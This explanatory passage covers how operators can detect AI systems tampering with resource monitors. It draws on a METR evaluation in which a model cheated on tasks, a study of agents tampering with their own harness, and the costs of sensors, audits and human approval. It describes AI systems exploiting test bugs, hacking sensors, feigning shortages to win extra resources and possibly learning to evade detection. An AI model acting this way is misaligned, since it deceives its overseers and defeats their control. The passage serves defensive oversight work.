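In June 2026, a test of a more capable model showed how much a system's behaviour can disrupt a measurement, although the test measured ability, not resources. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of how much the model can do unaided than of how long it can run.

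METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
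| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving the cheating out affected the estimate because it removed all the data for several important long tasks. Similarly, an alert that discarded every suspicious reading would have the least information when someone was interfering with it. It is safer to treat those readings as unknown and have someone investigate.

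METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is not fixed. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was open enough for people to detect. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if operators of a resource alert detect fewer cases of tampering, the system may be tampering less, or the monitor may have become worse at detecting it.

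### Defences and their costs

Monitoring one resource with several sensors makes interference harder to conceal. Roger and colleagues give the example of two cameras watching a diamond. If an AI system hacks only one camera, their images conflict. Using different kinds of sensors, such as a server's internal power readings and an external power meter, is better still because a single flaw is less likely to affect both.

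The operator then has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors each have the 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, and their errors are unrelated:

| Rule for raising an alert | Shortages detected | False alarms in other hours | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reads low | 99.75% | 3.96% | One falsely low sensor can feign a shortage |
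| Both sensors read low | 90.25% | 0.04% | One falsely normal sensor can hide a shortage |

An operator can use both rules, raising the alert when either sensor reads low but giving the system extra resources only when both do. The operator has to pay for a second sensor and investigate about twice as many false alarms. Using both rules also doesn't help with a real shortage that the system has caused, because both sensors will correctly read low.

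Comparing token use with work completed can help with these shortages. If similar bugs normally take 100,000 tokens to fix, and an agent has used 400,000 without finishing, someone should look at its work before giving it more. But normal use varies too much for a very strict check. Bai and colleagues found that token use on a coding task can double from one run to another, so flagging every 50% excess would interrupt many honest runs. New kinds of work also have no past records to compare with.

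These checks need records that the system cannot alter, such as a provider's billing record can be. An agent may need to read its token count to pace its work, but it does not need permission to change the count. If an agent maintains a company's servers, protecting the record means that someone else has to maintain the monitoring. A protected record can still be inaccurate.

Audits can find tampering that other defences missed, but only after it has happened. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026) concerns agents that rewrite their own harness, the software around a language model that supplies its tools and instructions. The paper notes that a real change can involve many edits in several files, with no verified record of which edits are harmful.

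To test auditors, the researchers planted known tampering in recorded changes from three self-improving systems. They paired each harmful edit with a similar harmless one, so that an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the style of the model that wrote the planted edits. They also had an AI model, GPT 5.6 Luna, look for tampering in publicly released experiments. The tampering rates it found depend on its judgement, so they are less certain than the results on the planted cases.

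The US standards institute, NIST (2025), encourages evaluators to use transcript analysis tools to look for cheating and to share what they find. These tools can review far more of an agent's work than people could read. But NIST warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, so an audit that works today may need updating.

An operator who cannot audit every request for extra resources can choose some at random. Suppose auditors check one request in 20 and recognise every feigned shortage they examine. If a system feigns 20 shortages, the probability that they catch at least one is:

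1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Random audits would catch a single feigned shortage only 5% of the time, so they are better at finding repeated small requests than one large one. Someone should check a large request before granting it.

### Separating the alert from the remedy

An operator can also reduce what a system gains from tampering by making the alert only send a message, leaving a person or a separate program to decide what to do. A false alert then brings the system no extra resources by itself.

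The main argument for an automatic remedy is speed. A coding agent's memory use can jump by gigabytes in a second, before anyone could approve a response. People can also make mistakes or be overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff were during the power cut.

The argument for human approval is that a meter cannot show whether the work deserves more resources. A person may know that the operator set a low limit on purpose, or that the agent has spent most of its budget on the wrong problem. Automatic top-ups can also make a limit meaningless, because an agent that receives another 200,000 tokens whenever it has fewer than 200,000 left can keep spending indefinitely.

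Human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only the agent's explanation. The approver also needs an independent reading of the resources left, the expected use and the work completed so far, and enough time to examine them. Someone who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may start accepting them without checking.

A reasonable compromise is to let automatic remedies save work, slow the system down or pause it, but require a person's approval before it receives more resources or wider freedom to act. Pausing a token-limited agent, as Anthropic's spending cap does, often only delays its work. The person can then take longer to respond, because the agent uses no more of its budget while it waits.

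Physical systems cannot always wait safely. A drone still has to land, and a taxi that stops in an intersection blocks traffic. Such systems need an automatic response and enough reserve to reach a safe state. Letting a robot return to its charger is also a fairly safe exception to the rule about extra resources, because the battery limits how much energy the robot can take.

If a pause counts as a failure, it can still encourage a system to hide a shortage. An agent rewarded for completing tasks would then score better by continuing until its resources ran out. Developers can reduce this pressure by letting paused work resume and by not penalising justified early warnings. But if every pause excuses the agent from difficult work, pausing encourages it to fake shortages. The score therefore has to depend on whether the warning was justified, which again requires a measurement outside the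 agent.

For urgent work, an operator can approve a small extension in advance. On a budget of a million tokens, a single automatic extension of 10% limits the loss from a faked shortage to 100,000 tokens. Any further request goes to a person. The operator also needs a limit for the whole group of agents, because 500 agents receiving one extension each would add 50 million tokens.

Giving an agent more freedom to act calls for more caution than giving it more tokens, because a permission can remain in force until someone withdraws it, whereas tokens run out. If an agent gets stuck because it lacks access to a database, a person can retrieve the data or grant access that expires when the task ends. The alert shows that the agent needs help, but not that it should have more autonomy in future.
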